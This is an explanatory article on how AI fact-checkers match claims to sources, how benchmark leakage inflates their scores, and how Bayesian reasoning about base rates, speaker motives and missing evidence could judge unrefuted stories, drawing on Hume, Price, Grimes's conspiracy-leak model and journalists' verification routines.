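# Teaching AI fact-checkers to reason from motives, incentives and base rates

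## How AI fact-checkers work and where matching sources fails

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a factual claim is true. At organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact, which launched in 2007, journalists do this by hand. They pick a claim, look for evidence and publish a verdict with reasons. False material appears online faster than they can check it, so researchers have been building tools to do some or all of the work. Recent tools use a language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write.

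Most AI fact-checkers rely on source matching. They search for documents relevant to a claim and decide whether those documents support or contradict it. This works when somebody has already written something relevant, but it works much less well on the day a story first appears, when the only pages about it may be the story itself and copies of it.

### One claim, step by step

Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021), in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, divide the job into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification. Published research often leaves out some of these steps. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what professional fact-checkers need from such software, cites a content analysis in which only 31% of the papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence.

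*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) followed one claim through two versions of the same system. The claim was that Amy Coney Barrett, at her United States Supreme Court confirmation hearing in October 2020, made a remark about having seven children and being used to stupid questions.

**Picking the claim.** A live system searches incoming text for statements that can be checked and that matter to somebody. It can then compare them with past fact-checks to see whether they have already been checked, a step that *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) calls claim matching. Here, people had already picked the claim, which comes from AVeriTeC, a benchmark (a fixed test set with known answers) of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations.

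**Searching.** DEFAME, a leading system from 2025, sent two queries, one built from the claim's own words and one for the hearing transcript. SkillCheck, which is DEFAME plus instructions distilled from the fact-checking guidelines of the news agency Agence France-Presse, sent three, for a transcript, quotations and video. For each query, the program retrieved the five closest items from a collection that mixes useful pages with many distractors.

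DEFAME and SkillCheck both found that Barrett had held up a blank notepad, so she was speaking without notes. DEFAME took this as support for the quotation, but SkillCheck treated the quotation as a separate matter and found no primary source for its wording.

**Giving a verdict.** DEFAME answered "supported", which was wrong. SkillCheck answered "refuted", which matched the human label.

SkillCheck's answer was correct, but nothing it retrieved contradicted the claim. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) list the usual verdicts as supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information, and they specify that "not enough information" does not imply that a claim is false. By that definition, the retrieved documents justified only "not enough information". Reaching "refuted" also requires assuming that a remark this odd, made at a public hearing, would have turned up in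 a transcript or on video.

The same strictness kept SkillCheck from verifying a true claim, that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. DEFAME accepted estimates of 53–54% as close enough. SkillCheck required a statistic for the exact year, did not find one, and returned "not enough information".

Newer systems drop the fixed sequence of stages. In OpenFC, a single model decides after every result whether to search again, open a page or stop. It can make up to 30 tool calls and averages about nine. These systems still match claims against sources, though, and the quality of the evidence they find still limits their verdicts. Chen and colleagues report that earlier systems were 54.2–72.8% accurate when they found their own evidence and more than 81.6% accurate when people supplied it. Their own system, running on GPT-4o and using only open-web pages from before the claim, got 60.1%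 of 199 claims right.

### When nothing yet contradicts the story

A better search engine would close some of that gap. It would not help with a story that no page contradicts. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argued in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that this is normal for misinformation. False stories spread when many people want information and few credible answers exist. Counter-evidence (a document that contradicts the claim) tends to appear later, often written by a fact-checker.

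Their leading example is a rumour that producing COVID-19 vaccines might kill 500,000 sharks. If it were true, credible outlets would probably have reported it. Since it was false, nobody had any reason to publish a page stating that vaccine production would spare the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by challenging its assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

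To see how common this is, Glockner and colleagues took 100 false claims, 50 each from PolitiFact and Snopes, and read the full fact-checking article for each. They set aside 25 that involved things such as manipulated images and scam pages, then sorted the other 75 by the main way professional fact-checkers had refuted them.

| How the professionals refuted the claim | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
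| Evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| Evidence against the claimant's own source or reasoning | 35 | 47% |
| The claimant's source was not credible (satire, for example) | 14 | 19% |
| No trusted evidence supported the claim | 5 | 7% |
| Expert statements alone | 1 | 1% |

As researchers had defined the task, automated fact-checking could in principle handle only the 20 claims in the top row, which excluded the other 55, or 73%.

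For 49 of the 75 claims, the professionals depended on what the paper calls a source guarantee, which is assurance that the document they have is the claimant's source or refers to the same thing. One claim, for example, said that people in Holland were protesting against COVID-19 measures, when the protest was actually about gas extraction. An accurate news report on the gas protest contradicts the claim only for a reader who knows that both describe the same event, and the claim's text does not show this. A system that searches by content would have to know that the claim was false in order to recognise the document that refutes it. People solve this problem by tracing the post to its origin, which requires access to the claim's original setting, a condition Glockner and colleagues call context availability.

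The sample is small and comes from two English-language organisations that choose what to check. The 73% reflects how the task was defined and is not a measured failure rate. A 2026 agent that can open pages and follow links could recover some sources that a 2022 pipeline never looked for. The five claims in the fourth row are harder, because tracing sources cannot turn up a document that contradicts them. The professionals based their verdicts on the lack of support.

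The paper then states two requirements for the evidence in any realistic test. The evidence must be sufficient, meaning that a person could justify the verdict from it, and unleaked, meaning that it contains no information produced only after someone had verified the claim. Of the 16 datasets in the paper's survey, six contained false claims that researchers had generated or paraphrased from other material. The other ten contained real misinformation, but each failed at least one requirement.

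Leakage makes the scores unreliable, because much of what looks like checking is the model recognising a verdict that someone else has published. In MultiFC, a large collection of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations, an automatic search flagged leaked evidence for 69.7% of 16,244 false or misleading claims. When BERT, an early language model, was trained to predict PolitiFact's label from the search snippets alone, without the claim, it picked the right label for 59% of the claims with leaked evidence and 23% of those without it.

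*No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measures more exactly how much models gain from evidence published after a claim. They recovered publication dates for AVeriTeC's evidence and separated what was published before each claim from what came later. A model's accuracy was 78.2% with only the earlier evidence and 84.4% with all of it. For 54% of the claims in their time-ordered set, they found no evidence that they could date to before the claim. That share is an upper limit, because they had to drop many pages whose dates they couldn't recover. A model can also get hindsight from its training data. When Lu and Setiawan masked the names in the claims, so that the model could no longer recall how a particular story ended, the share of true claims that it recognised fell from 42% to 13%.

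*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how long the gap lasted for 4,392 claims built around world news events of November 2025. People judged which claims the available evidence could settle. Three days before the headline date, 3,698 were undecidable. That number fell to 1,598 on the day itself and 1,489 three days later, and most of those remaining were meant to be ambiguous. For events of this kind, the evidence arrives almost at once. But a language model wrote the claims from headlines and collected coverage, so coverage was certain to exist. An unrefuted fabrication, an invented story that no available source has yet contradicted, has no real event behind it for reporters to cover.

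Models also differ in how they respond to too little evidence. In the three-days-before condition, "ambiguous" was the right label for 84% of claims. Llama-3.3-70B scored 23.7% because it kept labeling claims "real" or "fake". Qwen3-32B scored 82.8%, slightly less than it would have scored by answering "ambiguous" every time.

### Fifteen models on PolitiFact's archive

The largest recent test of commercial models shows how much of their success comes from finding an answer someone has already written. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025; conference version July 2026), DeVerna, Yang and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek the same 6,137 claims from PolitiFact's archive. Each model received the claim and the name of whoever made it, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants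 on Fire", or answer that it lacked enough information.

The score is macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with the share of claims deserving the rating that receive it. Macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, and a perfect score is 1.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.26 | 0.14–0.32 for standard models |
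| With reasoning | 0.38 (o1, OpenAI's reasoning model) | about 0.06 better on average |
| With web search | 0.76 | large gains for OpenAI's models, losses for Google's |
| With curated summaries | 0.90 | 233% better on average |
| With search and curated summaries | 0.92 | best result of all |

The scores in the top row are low partly because a model must match the exact rating. It gets no credit for rating a "False" claim "Pants on Fire". DeVerna and colleagues mention an earlier study in which GPT-3, a much weaker model, reached nearly 70% accuracy when the ratings were reduced to true and false.

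The high scores need a further discount because the curated context consisted of summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. With six summaries per claim, the right one was included 98% of the time, so the models were mostly reading the answer from the summaries. Web search had a similar problem, since 46% of GPT-4o's search-based replies linked directly to the PolitiFact article on the claim. By the standard that Glockner and colleagues set, this is leaked evidence. The design is still sensible for a service that looks up existing fact-checks, and the authors recommend it for that use.

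DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their reasoning over it. Their figures support this for claims that somebody has already checked. The conclusion does not apply to a new fabrication, for which the right information does not exist yet, and they acknowledge that they did not test breaking news. The small gain they found from reasoning also does not settle whether reasoning could help with new fabrications. In their test without search, models had to reproduce one organisation's six-step rating from memory, and careful thought about motives or frequencies is a poor way to tell "Mostly false" from "Half true".

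The models' failure to abstain is the more worrying result. They should have answered "not enough information" when they weren't given the matching summary, but they seldom did. They assigned a truth rating to about 90% of all claims.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but a newer one also depends on search. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 53.4% on AVeriTeC without tools and 77.0% with its provider's own web search. Part of the gain may again be leakage, because that search bypassed the filters the team built to keep its own agents from seeing fact-checking sites and any page dated after the claim.

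### What is left when the search comes back empty

A person who reads a startling story that nobody has yet confirmed or denied can still ask how often such things happen, who would gain from telling the story, and whether the silence is suspicious. Professional verifiers have routines for answering these questions, and probability theory expresses the same reasoning exactly, using three terms.

- The **base rate** is how often something happens among comparable cases.
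- The **prior** is the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence at hand. A base rate is the usual way to set it.
- The **likelihood ratio** is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Above 1 it favours the claim, below 1 it counts against it, and at 1 the evidence is worthless.

Bayes' rule connects them. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

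posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account.

Suppose a search finds no credible outlet reporting a claim of the kind PolitiFact checks. Glockner and colleagues counted PolitiFact's verdicts by year and found that fewer than 10% of the claims it selected in 2021 were correct. A base rate of 10% gives prior odds of 1 to 9 that the claim is true. Suppose also that the story is a week old and that reporters would want to cover it. The probability of finding no coverage might then be 0.2 if the story is true and close to 1 if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.2. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 45, or about a 2% chance that the claim is true.

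When a story is one hour old, silence is expected whether or not it is true. If the probability of silence is 0.9 for a true story and 1 for a false one, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 and the posterior odds are 1 to 10. The chance that the story is true is then about 9%, down from 10%, so at this stage the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

The choice of base rate therefore matters a great deal. PolitiFact's claims are a bad sample of news in general, because its staff pick statements that look doubtful. If the same hour-old story came from a source whose reports prove true nine times in ten (an invented figure), the prior odds would be 9 to 1, and the same silence would leave the story 89% likely to be true. A checker that applied the PolitiFact rate to everything would reject many true stories, starting with those that sound strange.

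A source-matching system does not explicitly reason from motives, incentives or base rates. When its sources don't settle a claim, it should return "not enough information", but a poor system guesses instead. We don't yet know whether a language model can be taught to do better in these cases, using priors and likelihood ratios it can justify, or how many true but unlikely stories it would reject.

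## The calculation behind judging a claim by who would say it or do it

Suppose a post alleges that a named manufacturer faked the safety tests on one of its products. A search finds no outlet that repeats the story and nobody who denies it. A checker can still estimate the chance that the story is true from three inputs: how common such frauds are, how likely this report would be if the story were false, and what traces a real fraud should have left by now. The figures here are invented, and a real checker would struggle to find good ones, but they show which inputs affect the answer and by how much.

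### The same accusation from two sources

If 200 comparable manufacturers have not faked such tests for every one that has, the prior odds of faking are 1 to 200, a probability of about 0.5%.

Suppose the author of the post is a retired inspector with nothing to gain. If the fraud happened, the chance that the inspector would report it is 0.3, since many witnesses never notice or keep quiet. If it did not happen, the chance of the same report is still 0.01, because the inspector might, for instance, have misread a document. The likelihood ratio is 0.3 divided by 0.01, or 30. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 200 by 30 gives posterior odds of 30 to 200, so the story is about 13% likely to be true.

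An accusation can be more likely false than true even when it comes from an honest witness who almost never makes a false one. Suppose 20,100 manufacturers each have their own inspector, and 100 of the manufacturers faked their tests. The inspectors make 30 true accusations and 200 false ones, because even a 1% error rate adds up over 20,000 honest companies. A checker that labelled all 230 accusations "false" would be right 87% of the time but would dismiss 30 real frauds.

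If the author is an investor who has bet that the company's share price will fall, they profit when people believe the story. We therefore raise the chance of a false report from 0.01 to 0.1 and keep the chance of a true one at 0.3. The likelihood ratio drops to 3, and the probability that the accusation is true drops to about 1.5%. In the count of companies, there are now 2,000 false accusations and 30 true ones.

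Keeping the 0.3 for the investor is a simplification, because the investor would also be keener than the inspector to publish a true story. If the investor's chance of publishing a true story were 0.9, the ratio would be 9 and the probability 4.3%. So a source loses credibility for being willing to make the accusation when there is nothing to report, not for being eager to speak. A source who would make the accusation whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 0.5%. A source's interests can also make a claim more credible. If the company's own finance director makes the accusation and loses a career over it, the chance of a false report might be 0.001, which gives a ratio of 300 and a probability of 60%.

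### Deriving the discount from the speaker's interests

The jump from 0.01 to 0.1 was a guess. Kerem Oktar, a psychologist at Princeton, and colleagues built a model that derives such figures from what the speaker stands to gain. It describes motivational vigilance, which means adjusting trust in a statement to the speaker's intentions and incentives. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the model out in three formulas and uses it as a benchmark for language models. In the model, a speaker recommends something and a listener decides how much weight to give the recommendation.

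The first formula describes what the speaker wants:

R_Joint(a) = λ · R_L(a) + (1 − λ) · R_S(a)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as signing up for a credit card. R_L(a) is the listener's reward from that action and R_S(a) is the speaker's. The benevolence parameter λ runs from 0, where the speaker cares only about their own reward, to 1, where they care only about the listener's.

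The second gives the probability that the speaker says a particular thing:

P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) ∝ exp( β_S · Σ R_Joint(a) · π_L(a | u) )

The utterance is *u*, and A is the set of actions open to the listener. π_L(a | u) is the chance that a naive listener, one who takes every statement at face value, would do *a* after hearing *u*. Summing over A gives the joint reward the speaker can expect from saying *u*. The exponential turns that reward into a positive weight, and the sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so dividing each weight by the total of the weights gives a probability. β_S measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding thing to say, and at 0 the choice is random.

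The third formula is the listener reasoning backwards from the statement:

P_L(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ, A) · P(R_S) · P(R_L) · P(λ)

For every combination of the listener's reward R_L, the speaker's reward and the speaker's benevolence, the listener works out how likely the speaker would have been to say *u*. The listener multiplies this likelihood by the combination's prior probability, then sums over the speaker's reward and benevolence to get a belief about R_L. This is Bayes' rule again, with the likelihood calculated from the speaker's motives.

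A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Two credit cards are equally likely to be the better one. The better card is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0. A naive listener always follows the advice, β_S is 4, and any referral bonus for the recommended card is worth 1 to the speaker.

| Speaker | Recommends the card if it is better | Recommends it if it is worse | Likelihood ratio | Listener's belief that it is better |
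|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5, no bonus | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 | 88% |
| λ = 0.5, bonus | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 66% |
| λ = 0.9, bonus | 0.98 | 0.04 | 25 | 96% |
| λ = 0, bonus | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 50% |

The bonus is a second possible explanation for the recommendation, so the recommendation is weaker evidence about the card. Psychologists call this explaining away. The bonus has little effect on how convincing a benevolent speaker's advice is, which would have been 97% without it, but it makes a selfish speaker's advice useless as evidence.

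In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), Oktar and colleagues tested the model against people's judgments. In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a partner recommending a credit card, with a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Parallel stories covered houses and medicines. Trust rose with closeness and fell with the size of the incentive, and the average answers over the 16 combinations of relationship and incentive correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99. However, a crude rule, benevolence minus incentive, explained the individual answers just as well, so these correlations are weaker evidence for the model than they seem.

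In the second experiment, 555 people read versions in which the speaker's gain came with a gain for the listener, such as a bonus split equally between them. A larger incentive then increased trust. The model's predictions still correlated with the average answers at 0.96, while the crude rule's predictions were in the wrong direction. The researchers excluded 83 people who had not understood that the gains were shared, so the result describes only people who had.

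The second result is more useful for fact-checking because it means a checker shouldn't distrust everyone who gains from an accusation. The checker has to ask whether the gain depends on the accusation being true. Our investor makes money as soon as the market believes the accusation, even if it is false. Someone claiming a bounty that a regulator pays only after confirming the fraud also has a large incentive, but that incentive makes the accusation more credible.

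The model deals with recommendations, and a news report is only partly like one. A speaker with an agenda can also mislead without saying anything false. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues model listeners who guard against selective truth-telling. Their example is an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. Source matching would pass that statement, since a document would support every word of it.

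### What silence is worth

So far the calculation has ignored searches that find nothing. "Nobody has refuted it" and "nobody has confirmed it" are far from equal as evidence, though people often treat them as cancelling out.

The estimate for the inspector's post was 13%. If one in five false stories of this kind has been refuted by this early stage, a false story has a 0.8 chance of standing unrefuted, against about 1 for a true story, so the lack of a refutation has a likelihood ratio of 1.25. If other outlets would also have picked up nine in ten true stories by now, but only two in a hundred false ones, the chance of finding no such coverage is 0.1 for a true story and 0.98 for a false one, a ratio of about 0.1.

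| What the search finds | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | The 13% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refutation | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 16% |
| No corroboration | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1.5% |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 1.9% |
| Corroboration | 0.9 | 0.02 | 45 | 87% |

The "neither" row assumes that the missing coverage and the missing refutation are independent, given whether the story is true. The missing refutation barely changes the odds because most false stories also lack one at this stage. The missing coverage cuts the odds to a tenth because a true story would very probably have had some. It weakens the honest inspector's report as much as an obvious financial motive weakened the investor's.

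These figures apply only to one moment and one kind of story. Missing coverage is weak evidence against an hour-old story, as before, and it would be weak evidence at any age against a story about fraud at a small firm in a town with no newspaper. "Traces" should also include things other than news, such as a product recall, a court filing or a halt in sales, and a checker has to think of these before it can notice that they are missing.

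The quality of the search matters as well. Suppose the tool finds existing coverage only half the time. The chance of a hit falls to 0.45 for a true story and 0.01 for a false one, the ratio for an empty search rises to 0.56, and an empty search lowers the 13% only to 8%. An AI fact-checker that treats a failed search as if no coverage existed will reject true stories because its search engine is poor.

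### Who would have to organise it

While "who would say this?" is about the report, "who would do this?" is about the event and so affects its prior odds. The prior odds of 1 to 200 were for faked tests in general. If the story also requires an independent laboratory to go along, and laboratories would do so one time in ten, the prior odds fall to about 1 to 2,000. Each further participant whose cooperation was in doubt lowers them again, though by less when one boss can order everybody to comply. A story also deserves a low prior if the organiser's expected gain doesn't exceed the expense and the risk, as when somebody stages an elaborate operation to get something they could have got with a phone call.

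The checker should ask the same questions about the possibility that the story is a lie. One person can invent a post in a few minutes, but a false story backed by forged filings in a public register and by two officials lying on the record would itself require a conspiracy. The checker should compare that conspiracy with the one the story alleges.

A base rate for conspiracies is hard to choose because it depends on what counts as one. Conspiracies are common if every price-fixing deal and office cover-up counts, but very rare if only grand plots by governments do. Dentith (2016), in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation*, argues that the usual claim that conspiracies are unlikely rests on such choices of definition.

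A secret that many people share can also leak, and that gives silence another use: if the plot were real, somebody would have talked by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this. If N people share a secret and each has a probability *p* of letting it out in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the chance that the secret is out after *t* years is

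L = 1 − e^(−tφ)

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came to light.

| Case | People assumed to know | Years kept | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the mass surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee, where US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
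| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes used the lowest rate, to give conspirators the benefit of the doubt. At that rate, a faked moon landing involving all 411,000 people NASA employed in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. A vaccine cover-up by 22,000 people, the staff of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, would have taken about 35 years to reach the same chance of exposure.

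Within days, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, that Grimes had applied a formula for a constant leak rate to groups whose members die off. The resulting curves fell over time, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced tφ with the accumulated sum of φ over time. The results for groups of constant size, which include the moon landing and the vaccines, did not change.

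The formula also treats φ, a probability that can't exceed 1, as a rate per year, so no group, however large, can reach a 95% chance of exposure in under three years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses weeks instead, with nearly the same leak rate per person, and a group of about 890,000 drug-company employees reaches 95% in 45 weeks. In the 2016 paper, 714,000 drug-company employees needed 3.17 years. The yearly version errs in the conspirators' favour, but the result shouldn't depend on the unit of time.

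The larger problem is the data. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are far too few and that the head counts are guesswork, since the NSA figure includes the whole workforce, even janitors. The rates in the table differ sixtyfold, which makes a large difference for mid-sized secrets. If 1,000 people had known of our manufacturer's fraud for ten years, the chance of a leak by now would be 4% at the lowest rate and 89% at the highest. With no leak, the prior odds of 1 to 200 would fall to 1 to 208 at the lowest rate, or about 1 to 1,760 at the highest. Grimes's abstract states that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but his lowest rate does not support this.

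*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) gives the fullest critique. Hagen repeats the philosopher David Coady's objection that the sample can include only exposed conspiracies, so the estimated leak rate may be too high. Hagen also argues that far fewer people really knew than were on the payroll, and suggests that a few hundred might have been enough to fake a moon landing.

This second objection is weaker than it looks, because insiders have to be counted the same way for NASA as for PRISM. At Grimes's lowest rate, 300 NASA insiders would have only a 6% chance of exposure over fifty years. But that rate came from dividing the one PRISM leak among 30,000 NSA employees. If PRISM also had only 300 real insiders, the rate per insider would be a hundred times higher, and the 300 at NASA would have a 99.7% chance of exposure.

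Hagen's stronger objection is that a leak doesn't always end a secret, as Grimes assumes it does. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it, but little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972, and an editorial that another group sent to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* got no response. Hagen also dates the Tuskegee deception from its start in 1932, which makes it 40 years old at exposure instead of 25. The change lowers the estimated leak rate by only about a third, but it shows that a secret can last decades with thousands of people in a position to know.

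When a checker faces a new story, "somebody would have talked" is often a weak argument, because the story may come from somebody who did talk. Leaks also take time. At Grimes's lowest rate, a month-old secret shared by 100,000 people has only about a 3% chance of having leaked. The model is better suited to old and very large plots, which few people expect the news to confirm soon.

### Hume, Price and the lottery

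The calculation rests on a comparison Hume made in his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*. When someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that the witness should "deceive or be deceived" or that the event happened, and he rejects whichever is the greater miracle. On one reading of Hume, a report makes a story more likely than not only if the report's likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against the story. The accusation against the manufacturer needs a ratio above 200, and the inspector's report has a ratio of 30, so the report alone doesn't make the accusation more likely than not.

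Hume's essay also considers motive. Its grounds for suspecting testimony include witnesses who are few, who contradict each other or who have "an interest in what they affirm". The interest need not be money. Hume observes that when two young people of similar rank have met twice, country people say they will marry, because they enjoy telling such news and being the first to tell it, while sensible people wait for better evidence. He would trust witnesses most when they have a reputation to lose and the event was so public that a lie would certainly be exposed. Those conditions make a false report less likely and increase the number of traces a true event would leave.

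Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, replied to Hume in a 1760s dissertation, reprinted in Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000). Price thought that an event's improbability beforehand was no objection to a report of it. In his view, people rightly believe, on the slightest testimony, many particular facts that would have seemed hugely improbable if they had only imagined them. If testimony is right ten times for each time it is wrong, he argued, it gives odds of ten to one for an event, even if the odds against that event had been a hundred to one.

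Earman, a philosopher of science, uses a lottery analysed by the French mathematician Laplace to show when a claim can be judged by its source's reliability alone. A witness who misreports one draw in ten announces that ticket 79 has won, out of N tickets. If 79 won, the chance of this announcement is 0.9. If another ticket won, the witness had to make an error and pick 79 from the N − 1 wrong numbers, a chance of 0.1/(N − 1). The odds against 79 winning were N − 1 to 1, so the N − 1 cancels and the announcement is 90% likely to be true whether the lottery has ten tickets or ten million. For the same reason, readers are right to believe a newspaper's lottery results.

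Suppose the witness has bet on 79 and so names 79 in every false announcement. The chance of hearing "79" when another ticket won is then 0.1, and with 1,000 tickets the probability that 79 really won drops from 90% to 0.9%. Earman gets the same figure from an urn with one white ball and 999 black ones and a witness who mistakes the colour one time in ten. A report of "white" is then true once in 112 times, because every mistake about a black ball produces that report, just as the bet makes every false announcement name 79.

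Price gave the example of a witness who is wrong as often as right and who reports that a particular side of a die came up twice in a row, when the odds against that are 35 to 1. He held that the report raises the probability of the event to one half. That is correct if the witness names one of the 36 possible results and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other 35. If the witness only answers yes or no when asked whether the event happened, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1 in 36.

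To judge an unlikely story, a fact-checker needs to consider how many other false stories the teller might have told instead. A report that a village team won 4–3 gives an improbable score, but nobody had reason to invent that score over any other, so a checker would be wrong to mark the report down for being improbable. People do choose to invent stories about faked safety tests, so the low prior for such a story counts in full. Real events can also look like inventions, so the checker should use this reasoning to decide how much evidence to demand, not to reach a verdict.

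Earman argues that for any witness who may lie or err, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. But a reliable enough witness, or enough independent ones, could make any story of non-zero probability believable. Charles Babbage used this second point against Hume in 1838. If a second inspector independently makes the same accusation against our manufacturer, the ratios multiply to 900 and the probability rises from 13% to 82%. Five investors with a ratio of 3 each would bring it to 55% on their own, provided they were independent. Five investors who hold the same bet and read the same post are closer to one witness than to five, and a website that copies the inspector's post adds no evidence.

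### Is this the genetic fallacy?

The genetic fallacy is to accept or reject a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it. A checker that marks down a story because its author profits from it appears to commit this fallacy.

The objection to judging a claim by its speaker is fair when the speaker offers reasons that others can examine. If the investor publishes the test records and the laboratory confirms that they are genuine, the investor's bet is irrelevant to what the records show, though it is still relevant to which records the investor left out. With bare testimony, however, the only reason to believe the story is that this person told it, and the strength of that reason depends on how readily such a person would tell it if it were false. Hume's list of suspicious witnesses and Earman's witness with a side bet both concern testimony of this kind.

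Despite the investor's motive, the post tripled the odds that the manufacturer had faked its tests, so it was still evidence for the accusation, though much weaker than the inspector's. The final probability was low because the prior was low. With even prior odds, the post would have made the accusation 75% likely. When a speaker has a motive to lie, their statement counts against the claim only if they are more likely to make it when it is false, which is unusual. So a checker that reasons "they profit, therefore it is false" does commit the fallacy.

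Deciding who has a motive is harder. Almost everyone who speaks in public gains something by it, and the figure of 0.1 for the investor rested only on common sense. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* raises the possibility that political polarisation works through these judgments of motive: partisans hear the same testimony, presume that speakers from the other side are selfish, and draw opposite conclusions by the same valid rule. A checker that set λ by a speaker's party would do the same. Better evidence would be what the source has said in the past when a false story would have benefited it, though a new account may have no such history.

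## How professional verifiers use motive and plausibility

Journalists and intelligence analysts often have to judge unconfirmed stories from sources with no track record. Their written procedures include questions about motive and likelihood, but they use the answers mainly to decide where to look next and rely on them less in the final judgment.

### Motive as the last of five checks

First Draft was a non-profit that trained journalists to deal with misinformation. First Draft's *Verifying Online Information*, which Shaydanay Urbani wrote and last updated in October 2019, divides the work on any photo, video, account or article into five checks:

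- **Provenance:** is this the original, or a copy?
- **Source:** who made it?
- **Date:** when did they make it?
- **Location:** where?
- **Motivation:** why?

Before starting on these, the reporter should ask whether the content relates to a real event. Urbani's example is a video of long queues and angry passengers at O'Hare airport in Chicago. The reporter should first look for reports of trouble at the airport, because a real breakdown there would produce many, and only then investigate who filmed the video.

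Urbani ranks provenance as the most important check, partly because judgments of motive depend on it. A post that looks like a sincere report may have begun as a running joke on the anonymous message board 4chan, or as part of a coordinated campaign. A reporter who has only a copy of the post will judge the motives of the wrong person.

The chapter on motivation is the shortest, because Urbani considers it "nearly impossible to verify" why somebody captured or shared something. The best a reporter can do is ask them, and they may not tell the truth. Urbani suggests considering whether the person was an accidental eyewitness, whether their posts suggest an activist or agitator, and whether they attended the event to film it from a particular perspective. Reporters can also check whether the person works for a government, a company or a research organisation, or belongs to online groups that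 promote a cause.

The answers to these questions help with the other four checks, though none of the questions is about whether the content is false. For example, if the person who filmed a protest also organised it, a reporter has a reason to look for footage from another angle, because an organiser is more likely than an accidental eyewitness to have staged the scene.

Urbani also warns reporters about their own gut reactions, and about growing attached to one theory and missing the evidence against it. PolitiFact's staff seem to have made a similar mistake when they reviewed Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. They marked as wrong its statement that physics is traditionally the first prize presented at the Nobel ceremony. Mike Caulfield, who has taught students to check facts for fifteen years, caught PolitiFact's error with a language model that had his routine in its instructions.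 In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, he says the staff had probably looked up the order in which the prizes are announced, which starts with medicine. PolitiFact has since corrected the article.

### Finding out who is behind a claim

Fact-checkers learn about a source's interests mostly by reading what other people have written about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, called this lateral reading. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), they watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and read it closely, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to find out who ran it. They reached better-founded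 conclusions in much less time.

The study included only ten fact-checkers, and they judged websites rather than reports of events. The method also requires that someone has already written about the source, so it works for a lobby group with a long record but not for a new account.

The same habit appears in Caulfield's guide *Web Literacy for Student Fact Checkers* (Hapgood, 2018), which teaches students, among other things, how to find out who paid for a website.

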